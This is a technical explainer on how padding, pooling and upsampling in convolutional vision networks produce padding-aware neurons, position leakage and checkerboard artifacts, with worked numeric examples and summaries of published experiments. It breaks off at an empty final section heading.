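# Units in vision networks shaped by architecture: padding, border, pooling and upsampling artifacts

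## What do padding, striding and pooling do to an image inside a network?

A convolutional neural network is a program that analyses or produces images by passing them through a stack of layers, each of which turns one set of number grids into another. Engineers choose the architecture, or arrangement of layers, and training on example images then sets the weights, the numbers inside the layers. Some parts of a trained network get their form largely from the architecture, although people who study networks often interpret the parts as detectors of things in the world, such as edges, fur or wheels. Examples include units that respond to the frame of zeros around a padded image, last-layer weights that form horizontal stripes, and enlarging layers that leave checkerboard patterns in the images they produce. Such a pattern is an architectural byproduct, meaning that it appears because of a design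 choice and changes when that choice changes. Only a few operations produce these patterns, and examples with small whole numbers are enough to explain them.

### Convolution, stride and receptive field

A convolution slides a small block of weights, called a kernel, over an image. At each position, it multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. For example, the image might be a grey one, five pixels high and five wide, in which every row is 2 2 2 7 7, so the left part is dark and the right part bright. The kernel might be a 3 × 3 block in which every row is −1 0 1. At the top-left corner of the image, the kernel covers nine pixels of value 2, so the sum is 0. One step to the right, it covers columns of 2, 2 and 7, and the sum is 3 × (7 − 2) = 15. At the last step, it covers columns of 2, 7 and 7, and the sum is again 15. Because the image's rows are identical,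 the sums are the same further down, and the output is a 3 × 3 grid in which every row is 0 15 15. This kernel, a textbook edge detector named after Judith Prewitt, measures how much brighter the right side of a patch is than the left, so the high values mark where dark turns to bright.

In a real network the weights come from training, and the input is usually a stack of grids, with three for a colour photograph and often hundreds deeper in the network. The kernel has one 3 × 3 slice for each input grid, so a kernel applied to 64 grids has 576 weights. The layer adds the results from all the slices, plus a learned constant called the bias. The grid of outputs is called a feature map, or channel. Each layer has many kernels, and each kernel makes its own feature map from the same input. One channel, produced by applying one kernel at every position, is a unit, also called a neuron or filter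 in the literature. Most networks then pass each sum through the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

The kernel need not visit every position. The stride is the number of positions it moves at each step, and with a stride of 2 the example above yields a 2 × 2 map whose rows read 0 15. Dumoulin and Visin (2016), in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*, point out that this amounts to computing the full map and keeping every second value. They also give the general rule for the size of the output. For an input i positions wide, a kernel k wide, a stride s and p extra positions added at each end, the output is

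o = ⌊(i + 2p − k) / s⌋ + 1

positions wide, where the half-brackets mean rounding down.

Each value in the example depends on a 3 × 3 patch of pixels, which is its receptive field. Each value in a second 3 × 3 layer would depend on a 3 × 3 block of first-layer values, and therefore on a 5 × 5 patch of pixels. Every further 3 × 3 layer adds two pixels to the width, or four if it comes after one layer of stride 2, or eight if it comes after two. In modern networks, the receptive field is typically several times the size of the image, as Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) note in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*. A value in the middle of a late feature map can then depend on the whole image, including its borders, and on any padding around it.

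### Padding

A 3 × 3 kernel that stays inside the image cannot be centred on the outermost pixels, so each layer trims one position from every side. The 5 × 5 image became 3 × 3, and a second layer would leave a single number. Padding prevents this loss by surrounding the layer's input with made-up values. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, give two reasons for padding. One is that it keeps maps from shrinking, which allows deep networks, inputs of any dimensions, and designs that join maps from different layers.

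The other reason for padding is that it makes the kernel cover border pixels more often. A 3 × 3 kernel covers a pixel well inside the image in nine of its placements. It covers a corner pixel in only one placement without padding, four with a one-pixel frame, and nine with a two-pixel frame. Programmers call these options "valid", "same" and "full". Full padding covers all pixels equally, but it is impractical because the maps grow at every layer. The usual choice is "same", which keeps the map size but still covers the corners less often than the interior.

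The values that fill the frame are a separate choice from its width. The table shows the common options, first on a row of four numbers from PyTorch's *Source code for torch.nn.modules.padding* (PyTorch is a widely used programming library for neural networks), then on the edge example.

| Padding | The row 4 5 6 7 with two values added at each end | Middle row of the edge example with a one-pixel frame, before ReLU |
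|---|---|---|
| None | 4 5 6 7 (nothing added) | 0 15 15 (no frame) |
| Zero | 0 0 4 5 6 7 0 0 | 6 0 15 15 −21 |
| Reflect | 6 5 4 5 6 7 6 5 | 0 0 15 15 0 |
| Replicate | 4 4 4 5 6 7 7 7 | 0 0 15 15 0 |
| Circular | 6 7 4 5 6 7 4 5 | −15 0 15 15 −15 |

Zero padding adds zeros around the image. Reflect padding mirrors the values next to the border without repeating the border value. Symmetric padding also mirrors but repeats the border value, so padding the row 4 5 6 7 by two on each side gives 5 4 4 5 6 7 7 6. Replicate padding copies the outermost value outwards, and circular padding continues with the values from the opposite side.

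In the right-hand column, the two 15s mark the real edge and appear with every type of padding. The 6 and the −21 under zero padding are false edges. They measure the contrast between the image and the zeros, which is larger on the right because the image is brighter there. Circular padding also produces false edges, because it places the bright side of the image next to the dark side. Reflect and replicate padding add none here, but Alsallakh and colleagues show that reflect padding gives the outermost pixels less influence than their neighbours.

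A modeller sometimes knows what lies beyond the edge of an image. *Towards Spatio-Temporal Extrapolation of Phase-Field Simulations with Convolution-Only Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that imitates a physics simulation. The network uses circular padding at the left and right edges and zeros only at the top, where the simulated quantities stay close to zero. Modellers don't know what lies beyond the edge of a photograph, but zeros are still the standard choice. PyTorch's *Conv2d* layer adds no padding unless the programmer requests it, and then uses zeros by default. Habit partly explains the choice. Another reason, given in *Padding Aware Neurons* (Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres, 2023), is that models with constant padding score better when the test images come from the same source as the training images. This is a questionable reason to prefer constant padding,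 since the padding may help by supplying a cue that has nothing to do with the objects.

### Pooling and transposed convolution

Pooling layers summarise small regions of a feature map. Max pooling divides the map into windows and keeps the largest value in each, with no weights to learn. The windows are commonly 2 × 2 with a stride of 2, which halves the map's height and width. The output keeps the strength of the best match in each window but not its exact position.

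Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, leaving one number per unit. *Network In Network* (2013) introduced it. Earlier classifiers flattened the last feature maps into one long list and passed it to fully connected layers, which have a separate weight for every position in every map. Averaging removed those weights and so reduced overfitting (learning the training images too closely) considerably. *Network In Network* also argues that averaging should make the network less sensitive to shifts of the input, because it sums out the spatial information, and that it pushes each final feature map to act as a confidence map for one category.

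Networks that produce images need the opposite operation, which turns a small grid into a larger one. A transposed convolution multiplies the whole kernel by each input value and adds the resulting patch to the output; the stride is now the distance between neighbouring patches. With the inputs 4 and 5, the kernel 1 2 1 and a stride of 2, the patches are 4 8 4 and 5 10 5. They overlap at one position, where 4 and 5 are added, so the output is 4 8 9 10 5. Many papers call this "deconvolution", a name Dumoulin and Visin advise against because in mathematics a deconvolution undoes a convolution. A transposed convolution restores the size of the earlier grid, but not necessarily its values.

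### Equivariance, invariance and the expected blindness to position

Two words describe what a shift of the input does to the output. In the notation of Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, A is an image, g a shift and f the network or some part of it. The function f is equivariant to the shift if f(g(A)) = g(f(A)): move the image three pixels to the right, and the feature map moves three positions to the right and is otherwise unchanged. It is invariant if f(g(A)) = f(A), so that the output does not change at all. An equivariant map still records where things are. An invariant output has lost that record. (Both properties concern shifts only; *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, adds that convolution is not equivariant to rotation or to changes of scale.)

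These definitions led to an argument that persuaded most of the field. A convolution applies one kernel everywhere, so a shifted object produces the same responses in shifted places. The mean of the feature map doesn't depend on the order of its values, so it is the same wherever the object lies. A classifier that receives only such means therefore has no access to absolute position, meaning where something lies relative to the image frame. Fully connected layers could use position because they have a weight for each place, but networks that end in global average pooling, such as the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, don't apply such a layer directly to their feature maps. *Machine Learning* (2025), a broad review, still teaches that repeated pooling down to a vector with no spatial index makes these networks label a dog "dog" wherever it stands.

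Pooling with a stride can make a network's output change when its input shifts. Suppose one row of a feature map reads 0 3 9 0 0 0. Max pooling in windows of two gives 3 9 0, with a mean of 4. If the row shifts one position to the right, the windows divide it differently and the result is 0 9 0, with a mean of 3. If it shifts by two, the mean is 4 again. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues describe this kind of variation, which repeats with the size of the pooling window, in networks that end in global average pooling. Average pooling would have avoided the change, since the mean of the row is 2 before and after the shift. *Generalization capabilities of translationally equivariant neural networks* (2021) proves that if the windows tile the map exactly, averaging within them and then averaging the results equals averaging everything at once. The variation under max pooling is a real failure of invariance,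 but it depends on how an object lines up with the pooling grid and does not by itself distinguish the left of an image from the right.

The larger gap is in the first step, the claim that shifting an object only shifts the network's responses. This holds on an endless image or one that wraps around, but a real image has borders. A kernel near the border can cover both the object and the padding, and because the padding doesn't move with the object, the response can change. Kayhan and van Gemert showed that a network with a single convolutional layer and a global maximum at the end learned to tell a patch in the top-left corner from an identical patch at the bottom right, without error.

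### Three byproducts, and the habit of reading units as detectors

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues examined filters in three popular pretrained classifiers and found that roughly 2% were padding-aware neurons, units whose activations at the padded border differ sharply from those anywhere else. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) described uniform horizontal stripes in the weights of the last convolutional layer of networks that use global average pooling. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traced the fine checkerboard patterns in many machine-generated images to transposed convolutions whose patches overlap unevenly.

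All three interfere with a common way of finding out what a unit does, in which a researcher collects the images, or the spots within images, where its activation is highest and names what they have in common. The results are often persuasive. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* repeats the standard picture, in which early filters resemble edge detectors and later ones resemble objects. But a unit's strongest response canMislead. The mirror image of the kernel used above, with rows of 1 0 −1, detects bright-to-dark edges. With zero padding and a ReLU, the middle row of its output on the example image is 0 0 0 0 21, so it responds only at the image's right border and could be mistaken for a border detector. The opposite mistake is just as easy, because a unit that specialises in the border also has top-scoring images, and an observer could invent a meaning from whatever they show, perhaps skies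 if the unit favours the top.

The stripes in the weights, which Petrov and colleagues first took for a bug, are linked to pooling, but they also depend on the content of the training photographs. When the team trained on images rotated by 90 degrees, the stripes turned vertical.

Checkerboard patterns can distort feature visualizations, which are images meant to show what a unit detects. To make one, a researcher starts from noise and changes the image step by step to raise the unit's activation, following the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects that activation. Computing the gradient of a convolutional layer is a transposed convolution. Odena and colleagues point out that the gradient can therefore contain the same checkerboard pattern and introduce it into the image.

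## How can a convolution reveal where in the image it is?

The border of an image can add information about position to a convolution's output in two ways. The padded zeros can contrast with the image, which marks the positions next to them. A kernel's response to something near the border can also fall outside the output grid and be discarded. A design that prevents one of these effects may not prevent the other, and some of the disagreement in the literature comes from experiments in which only one was present.

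### Contrast with the padding

The kernel (−1, 1, 0) subtracts from each value its left neighbour. On a row of six ones, this gives 1 − 1 = 0 everywhere except at the first value, which has a padded zero on its left and gives 1 − 0 = 1. The output, 1 0 0 0 0 0, marks the left end of the row, even though the input and kernel were the same everywhere. This kernel is a toy version of the padding-aware neurons in pretrained classifiers. A second layer with the kernel (1, 0, 0) copies each value from its left neighbour, which moves the 1 inward and gives 0 1 0 0 0 0. A third layer with the same kernel gives 0 0 1 0 0 0. Reflect padding removes the mark because it puts a copy of the second value, also 1, to the left of the first, so the difference there is 0 too.

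A network can produce a row of ones from any photograph, using a unit with all its weights at zero and a bias of 1. Hwang and Kang (2022), in *Universal Approximation Property of Fully Convolutional Neural Networks with Zero Padding*, start a proof from this constant map. They apply a three-wide kernel to it and set the bias to minus the sum of the weights. The output is then zero everywhere except at the two ends, where one of the weights falls on a padded zero. Further layers shift these end marks inward, so n layers can mark any of the n − 1 positions nearest either end.

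The marks can serve as masks that select a position. If a network has multiplied each value by its two neighbours, then multiplying the resulting map by 0 1 0 0 0 0 keeps the result at the second position and erases the others. A perfectly equivariant network could not do this. Hwang and Kang combine such pieces to prove that zero-padded convolutional networks can approximate any continuous function that turns a row of d values into another row of d values, including functions that treat every position differently. With three-wide kernels and d of at least 4, the minimum depth is d − 1 layers, because information from the last input needs that many layers to reach the first output. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but training may never find them. It also assumes a stride of 1, so a row of 224 values would need 223 layers. Practical networks cover that distance in far fewer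 layers because they use larger strides, which shrink the map.

Earlier experiments had suggested that padding provides position information. *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* (2020) trained a small network to output the same position pattern, such as a bright blob in the middle, for every image. When this network had no padding and took the images directly as input, it recovered almost no position information. Adding a one-pixel frame of zeros improved the result, and a two-pixel frame improved it further.

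Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran a cleaner test in *An Investigation on The Position Encoding in Vision-Based Dynamics Prediction*. Their network predicts the motion of three simulated billiard balls. It computes a feature map of the whole table, cuts out the part under each ball, and passes these cut-outs to a module that predicts the next positions. They replaced the visual input with a constant, so any difference between the cut-outs had to come from something other than the picture. When the input was all ones and the network used zero padding, the prediction error was 3.11, close to the 2.72 of the network that received real images. With reflect, replicate or circular padding, the error was about 144. These three methods pad with copies of existing values, so a constant input stays constant at the border.

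Zero padding also failed to provide position information when the values next to it were zero. Given an input of zeros and no biases, the zero-padded network had an error of 144, because every map stayed at zero. With biases, the error was 2.97, because the first layer turned the blank input into a non-zero constant, which differed from the next layer's zero padding.

All four padding types worked when the input was random noise. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the noise making each location different. This explanation fits noise that stays fixed throughout training, since the network can learn it like a map, better than noise redrawn at every training step, which worked equally well. Constant inputs are therefore a special case, and reflect padding need not hide the border of a varied image. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) reports that zero padding gives trained networks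 more position information than reflect, replicate and circular padding do, which is a weaker claim than saying the other three give none.

### Responses that fall outside the output

A convolution can also reveal position when the padded zeros match the background and so add no clue of their own. Suppose the row is dark except for a single dot of value 1 at either the left or the right end, and the kernel is (0, 0, 1), which shifts everything one place to the left. With zero padding, a dot at the right end moves to the fifth position. A dot at the left end would move just outside the row, to a position the layer doesn't compute, so the output is all zeros. A global maximum then gives 1 for the dot on the right and 0 for the dot on the left.

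The table shows both examples under five ways of handling the border. The last column lists how many times a three-wide kernel uses each of the six inputs.

| Convolution | Six ones, kernel (−1, 1, 0) | Dot at left, kernel (0, 0, 1) | Dot at right, kernel (0, 0, 1) | Uses of each input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid (no padding) | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 | 1 2 3 3 2 1 |
| Same, zeros | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 2 3 3 3 3 2 |
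| Same, reflect | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 2 4 3 3 4 2 |
| Same, circular | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 1 0 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 |
| Full, zeros | 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 −1 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 | 3 3 3 3 3 3 |

Valid convolution adds no zeros to contrast with the image, but it still loses the dot on the left. Reflect padding hides the border of a constant row but also loses the dot. Full convolution computes the extra outputs where the dot would land, so it loses no response, but its zeros stand out against a row of ones as much as those of ordinary padding. Only circular padding both hides the border and keeps the dot, but on a photograph it would join unrelated content from opposite sides.

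Kayhan and van Gemert gave the general form of the count. For a row of n values and a kernel 2k + 1 wide, let C(a) be the number of times the kernel uses the input at position a. Well inside the row, C(a) = 2k + 1. Near the left border,

valid: C(a) = a, for a up to 2k

same: C(a) = a + k, for a up to k

full: C(a) = 2k + 1, with no exception

and the right border mirrors this. With a five-wide kernel, valid convolution uses the first four inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 times, and same convolution uses the first two 3 and 4 times. Each missing use is a weight that never touches that input, and so a response that the layer cannot produce there. Kayhan and van Gemert conclude that valid convolution is the most open to exploitation of position, followed by same convolution with zeros, and that circular padding and full convolution are safe. For full convolution that conclusion holds only where nothing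 contrasts with the zeros.

Alsallakh and colleagues extended the counting from one layer to a whole network, VGG-19, by counting the paths through which each pixel can influence the output. Leaving out padding lowered the count in a wide region around the edge, and zero padding lowered it in a narrower one. Symmetric padding, which mirrors the border value too, gave every pixel an equal count. The output can still depend on position when the counts are equal. In the six-value row with symmetric padding, a three-wide kernel uses the first input three times, as often as the other inputs, but twice with its left weight, once with its middle weight and never with its right weight. The kernel (0, 0, 1) has only a right weight, so it still loses the dot.

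The leak through valid convolution is compatible with the 2020 finding that a small network without padding recovers almost no position, because the two results concern different outputs. Without padding, every value in a feature map is the same function of the patch beneath it, so a single value contains no information about where its patch lies unless the image content reveals it. The set of patches, however, depends on the image borders. No window extends past the top of the image, so an object near the top never appears in the lowest part of a large window, and a unit that responds to the object there will not respond anywhere in the map. The pooled result therefore depends on the object's position, even though no individual value encodes it.

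### How far from the border the signal reaches

Kayhan and van Gemert's one-layer network could tell whether a patch was in the top-left or bottom-right corner of an image. It had a single 5 × 5 kernel, zero padding, a ReLU and global max pooling. The rest of the image was black, so zeros from the image and the padding surrounded the patch in both corners, and contrast with the surroundings could not reveal its position. The network must have relied on responses that it kept in one corner and lost in the other.

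A single small kernel can reveal position only next to the image's edge. To test how far from the edge deeper networks can do so, Kayhan and van Gemert took 3,000 photographs from ImageNet, the standard collection for training classifiers, and shrank them to 56 × 56 pixels. They pasted each photograph onto two black 112 × 112 squares, in the top-left corner of one and the bottom-right corner of the other. They then added a black border of 0, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 pixels around each square. The networks had to classify the images by which corner of the square held the photograph.

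BagNet-33, whose receptive field is only 33 pixels wide, managed the task near the image border and failed far from it. ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121, which have much larger receptive fields, succeeded farther from it, and ResNet-18 still succeeded with a border of 128 pixels. ImageNet classifiers usually receive photographs 224 pixels wide, in which no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge. However, ResNet-18 shrinks its maps by a factor of 32 in all, so 128 pixels are only four positions in its last map.

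Kayhan and van Gemert also varied the training. Networks with frozen random weights and a trained classifier on top could tell the corners apart when they were fairly close to the border. Frozen weights from ordinary ImageNet training worked at greater distances, and networks trained on the task itself did best. The result for frozen ImageNet weights matters most here because nobody had trained those layers to report position. It shows that position was available in their output, but not that the original classifier used it. The test also does not separate the two mechanisms, because in a network with several layers, biases can turn a black canvas into a non-zero background, as they did in the billiards experiment, and the padding then contrasts with that background.

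### The Red-Green test and its grey background

Kayhan and van Gemert's best-known experiment tested whether a network would use position when the task didn't require it. Each image showed a red and a green block, 4 × 4 pixels each, on a black 32 × 32 background, and the network had to classify which block was on the left. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top, about 8 pixels down on average, when red was on the left, and always near the bottom when green was. The network could therefore learn either the order of the colours or the vertical position of the blocks. One test set kept this arrangement, and the other swapped the vertical positions. The network had four convolutional layers, three of them with a stride of 2, followed by global max pooling.

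With the heights swapped, valid convolution scored 0.2% and same convolution with zero padding scored 8.4%. Guessing would give about 50%, so these networks had learned to classify by height, which gave the wrong answer on the swapped images. Full convolution scored 89.7% on both test sets, and circular padding scored 73.7% on both. Kayhan and van Gemert concluded that full convolution had removed the network's access to position.

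*Unveiling The Mask of Position-Information Pattern Through the Mist of Image Features* (Lin, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that the background undermines that conclusion. Black pixels have the value zero, so zero padding continues a black background exactly. Lin and colleagues repeated the test on black and grey backgrounds. On black, full convolution with zero padding again scored about 89% with the heights swapped. On grey, that score fell to 4.8%, while the score with the original arrangement rose to 100%.

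| Convolution | Heights swapped, black (Kayhan and van Gemert) | Heights swapped, black (Lin and colleagues) | Heights swapped, grey (Lin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0.2% | 3.2% | 30.1% |
| Same, zeros | 8.4% | 3.2% or about 12% | 5.0% |
| Full, zeros | 89.7% | 89.2% | 4.8% |
| Same, circular | 73.7% | 80.3% | 72.8% |
| Full, circular | | 93.1% | 92.4% |
| Same, reflect | | 15.7% | 20.0% |
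| Full, reflect | | 11.7% | 17.2% |
| Same, replicate | | 43.4% | 33.2% |
| Full, replicate | | 93.7% | 95.0% |

(For same convolution with zeros on black, Lin and colleagues list 3.2%, but the difference they give between the two test sets implies about 12%. Both are far below chance.)

The collapse of full convolution is what we would expect from the six-value examples. Full convolution keeps responses from disappearing but still pads the image with zeros. On a black background, these zeros were indistinguishable from the scene, and the equal scores on the two test sets suggest that the background stayed at zero through all four layers, as it would in a network without biases. On a grey background, the zeros marked the border, and the network learned to use them.

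The objection therefore refutes the claim that full convolution with zeros removes position in general. It doesn't affect the broader claim that convolutional networks exploit position, and adds another example of it. The evidence also still supports the mechanism of lost responses. Valid convolution has no padded values to contrast with anything, yet it scored well below chance on both backgrounds. With the heights swapped, replicate padding scored 43% and 33% in same convolution, where responses can drop off the edge, and about 94% and 95% in full convolution, where they can't. Reflect padding fits less well, since full convolution didn't help it. The mirror image of a block may also be a sign of the border when it sits next to the block.

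Lin and colleagues added their own test, in which they slid the two blocks together from the top of the image to the bottom and counted the slides in which the network's answer changed at least once. A fully invariant network would never change its answer. Every version did so in at least 18% of 228 slides, which Lin and colleagues took as evidence that the networks had access to absolute position. For circular padding, the changes have a simpler explanation. As with max pooling, three layers of stride 2 make the answer depend on how the blocks line up with a grid, here eight pixels wide, and a single change is enough for a slide to count.

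Lin and colleagues note that full convolution might still make networks less sensitive to shifts. Kayhan and van Gemert found some evidence of this in photographs. They shifted each test image in a 200-class subset of ImageNet diagonally by up to 64 pixels. Full convolution raised the average accuracy of a ResNet-34 from 82.1% to 85.7%, and raised the share of image pairs that received the same answer after different shifts from 87.6% to 90.1%. The deeper ResNet-101 gained less than one percentage point on each measure.

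Full convolution also helped when training data was scarce. With 50 training images for each ImageNet class, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but with the full dataset the two designs performed about equally. On UCF101, a small set of video clips of human actions, a ResNet-34 improved from 37.0% to 46.9%. Full convolution increased the ResNet-50's training time by about 15%. These gains fit the idea that a network trained on little data relies on accidental regularities in where objects appear. They don't prove it, because full convolution also enlarges the maps and gives border pixels more influence, and either change could help for other reasons.

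### Position in image generators

Most of the later evidence comes from diffusion models, which generate a picture by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Position is useful to these models because they have to put the sky above the ground. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Position Encoding in Diffusion U-Net for Training-free High-resolution Image Generation*, studied Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose denoising network receives no explicit information about position. They inserted strips of zeros into the middle of its feature maps during image generation. The model treated the strips as new image borders, producing land or sea above a strip and sky below it.

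This is stronger evidence than a comparison of accuracies, because Zhou and colleagues moved the supposed cause and the layout of the picture moved with it. They also replaced the model's zero padding with reflect, replicate or circular padding, and only zero padding produced a sensible layout. That comparison is weaker evidence, because the model had learned with zero padding and a model trained with another kind might have found other cues.

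Zhou and colleagues use the mechanism to explain a known fault. When the model generates images of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, twice the width and height it was trained for, objects often repeat and the layout becomes disordered, particularly in the middle, where signals from the border have further to travel. A linear layer trained to read coordinates from the last feature map had an error of 0.006 at the original size but 0.039 in the central part of the larger image. Random features gave an error of 0.077. Adding artificial boundaries inside the map, softened so that they left no visible seam, reduced the central error to 0.010 and produced more orderly images. Circular padding gave an error of 0.033 at the original size, well below that of random features, so the linear layer probably also uses information that doesn't come from the border.

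Two papers on other tasks suggest that engineers may want to keep the position signal. *Per-channel autoregressive linear prediction padding in tiled CNN processing* (2025) tested networks that sharpen low-resolution images, and found slightly lower errors when the padding was a predicted continuation of the image than when it was zeros. It adds that for deliberately framed photographs, a network without zero padding may need another source of location information. *Some Modifications to Our End-to-End UAV Planner* (2026) describes a drone controller that plans a path for each region of the camera image. Its designers had expressed each region's inputs and outputs relative to that region's viewing direction, partly as a substitute for explicit position. Removing this step made no noticeable difference, which they attribute to position information leaking in from the zero padding. The scene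 may also have provided position cues, since the ground is usually below the horizon.

*An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) derives mathematically how a border can affect a denoiser's output. It shows that if each output pixel can depend only on a surrounding patch and the same rule must apply everywhere, the best possible denoiser pulls every patch of the emerging image towards similar patches in the training images, wherever in those images they occur. With zero padding, a patch that contains padded zeros can match only training patches that overlap the padding in the same way, so corners draw on corners, edges on edges and the interior on the interior.

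The theory predicts individual images. Given the same starting noise as trained ResNets, it accounted for a median of 90% to 96% of the variation in their outputs on four small image collections. When Kamb and Ganguli trained networks with circular padding on handwritten digits, the outputs looked more like a continuous texture of strokes and less like separate digits, as the version of the theory without borders predicts.

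How far position information reached from the border depended on both the network and the images. The ResNets had receptive fields of at most 17 × 17 pixels on 32 × 32 images, so at any one step the border could not affect the centre. The U-Net, another design, had a receptive field that covered the whole image. On celebrity faces, it best matched the version of the theory in which every pixel's exact location is available. On the other three datasets, of digits, clothes and everyday objects, it behaved as though position were available only near the border. Kamb and Ganguli suggest that the result differed for faces because eyes, noses and mouths appear in nearly the same places in every picture.

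## Which units detect the border, and does the network use them?

The experiments described so far show that feature maps can contain position information, but not which units put it there. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues searched for these units in three pretrained classifiers. In one of the three, they then changed the padding for those units alone and measured how the network's predictions changed.

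### Edge detectors and border detectors

Any edge detector can respond to the edge of the padding, as the Prewitt kernel did when it output 6 at the image's left border. Later layers could not locate the border from that value alone, because a faint edge inside a photograph might also produce 6.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that padding-aware neurons have lopsided kernels. An ordinary edge detector responds most strongly to a contrast at the centre of its kernel, but the edge of the padding never falls there. A lopsided kernel would respond most strongly to a contrast near one of its sides. This can't be the whole explanation, because as a kernel slides across a photograph, edges within the photograph fall at every position in the kernel, including near that side.

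Padding also differs from most image content because it is zero in every channel at once. A network could use this to detect the border. Suppose a layer receives 64 feature maps that have passed through a ReLU, so none of their values is negative. One of its units has a 3 × 3 kernel with weights of −1 in the left column for every map, zeros elsewhere, and a bias of 0.5. At the left border, that column covers only padding, so the unit outputs 0.5. Everywhere else, the column covers 192 values from the feature maps, and if they add up to 0.5 or more, the unit's own ReLU sets the output to zero.

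The unit therefore fires only where all 192 values in the column are zero or very nearly so. Even if 90% of all values were zero, independently of one another, all 192 would be zero at only about two positions in a billion. Real values are not independent, and a flat dark area can make many maps zero at once, so a real unit of this kind would make more mistakes. Detecting padding is easier in the diffusion models that Kamb and Ganguli analysed, because the input is a noisy image. An exact zero has probability zero in such an image, so a single zero is enough to identify the padding.

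Zero padding is harder to detect in a classifier's first layer. That layer receives only three channels, and programmers usually shift the pixel values so that zero stands for an average colour, which is common inside photographs. This may be why Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found no padding-aware neurons in the first layer of any of their networks.

### How the detection method works

One way to find border detectors is to look at their weights. In *Studying the characterization of deep CNN neurons*, a master's thesis from the same university, Garriga Estradé searched for patterns in neurons' weights and also tried clustering. But a unit deep in a network can have thousands of weights, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues used activations instead.

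They ran a random batch of object photographs from the Caltech101 dataset through each network. For every unit with a kernel larger than 1 × 1, they collected separate sets of activations from the top row, bottom row, left column, right column and remaining centre of the feature map. They compared each border set with the centre using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap, over all possible cut-off values, between the shares of the two sets that lie below the cut-off. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Most units had low values, averaging between 0.1 and 0.3 in the layers that the paper plots.

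An ordinary edge detector can also score high, because the border always contains the edge of the padding, whereas most of the centre contains no edge. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues therefore added a stricter comparison. For a border strip with k activations, they kept only the k highest and the k lowest activations from the centre, assuming that the centre contains at least as many edges as the strip. A border detector's activations at the border should stand out even from these extremes. They labelled a unit padding-aware if, for some border, the statistic passed a threshold of 0.5 both against the whole centre and against one of the two extreme sets.

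One unit in ResNet-50 passed the first test but failed the second. Its activations in the top row differed by 0.53 from those in the whole centre, but by 0.0 from the lowest activations in the centre. Edges in the centre produced equally low activations, so the unit was an ordinary edge detector.

### How many units there are, and which borders they detect

With this method, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found 81 padding-aware neurons in ResNet-50 (2.0% of the filters they examined), 138 in MobileNetV3 (2.7%) and 58 in GoogLeNet (1.7%). They left out 1 × 1 filters, which need no padding. The units appeared at many depths, but unevenly. In MobileNetV3, they made up 5 of the 16 units in the second layer, while several later layers had only one or two.

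The table shows which borders the units detected.

| Borders detected | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV3 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top only | 10 | 47 | 7 |
| Bottom only | 32 | 90 | 24 |
| Left only | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Right only | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Top and bottom | 8 | 9 | 7 |
| Left and right | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| All four | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| Other combinations | 5 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 81 | 193 | 58 |

About three quarters of the units detected a single border, most often the bottom one, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues don't explain why. The MobileNetV3 column adds up to 193, but they give that network's total as 138. They also report 193 padding-aware neurons in ResNet-50 at a looser threshold of 0.4, so they may have mixed up the two results.

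The counts depend heavily on an arbitrary threshold. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 raised the ResNet-50 count from 81 to 193, so the 2% figure reflects one cut-off on a continuous scale and does not mean that the network contains a distinct class of units of that size.

The counts for late layers are the least reliable. The last two layers examined contain 38 of the 81 units in ResNet-50 and 81 of the 138 in MobileNetV3. For standard photographs, 224 pixels wide, the feature maps in these layers are 7 × 7. A border strip then has 7 values and the centre 25, so the "extreme" set includes 28% of the centre, compared with about 2% in a 56 × 56 map. Standing out from the top 28% is much easier than from the top 2%, which may explain some of the padding-aware neurons counted in late layers. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues acknowledge that the method is less reliable on small maps, but they suggest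 that the network may also need the border's location for its final prediction.

The method also misses some units. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues distinguish "nascent" units, whose kernels touch the padding, from "downstream" units, which get the border signal from earlier layers. Their example of a downstream unit, from ResNet-50, responds along the second row from the top, where its 3 × 3 kernel touches no padding. The method counts the second row as part of the centre, so the unit's border response went into the set meant for ordinary edges. The unit scored 0.66 in the first test and 0.0 in the second, so it is not among the 81.

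The 81 nascent units respond to the border in varied ways. One has unusually low activations along all four borders and different values at the corners, so it could also help to locate corners. Another has high activations on the left and right borders, especially the left, and weaker responses to some edges inside the photograph. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced the network's zero padding with reflect padding, the border activations of both units became indistinguishable from those in the centre. The downstream unit also lost its response along the second row. Since the photographs stayed the same, this is good evidence that all three units respond to the padding rather than to something photographs tend to show near their edges.

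### What happens when these units lose the padding

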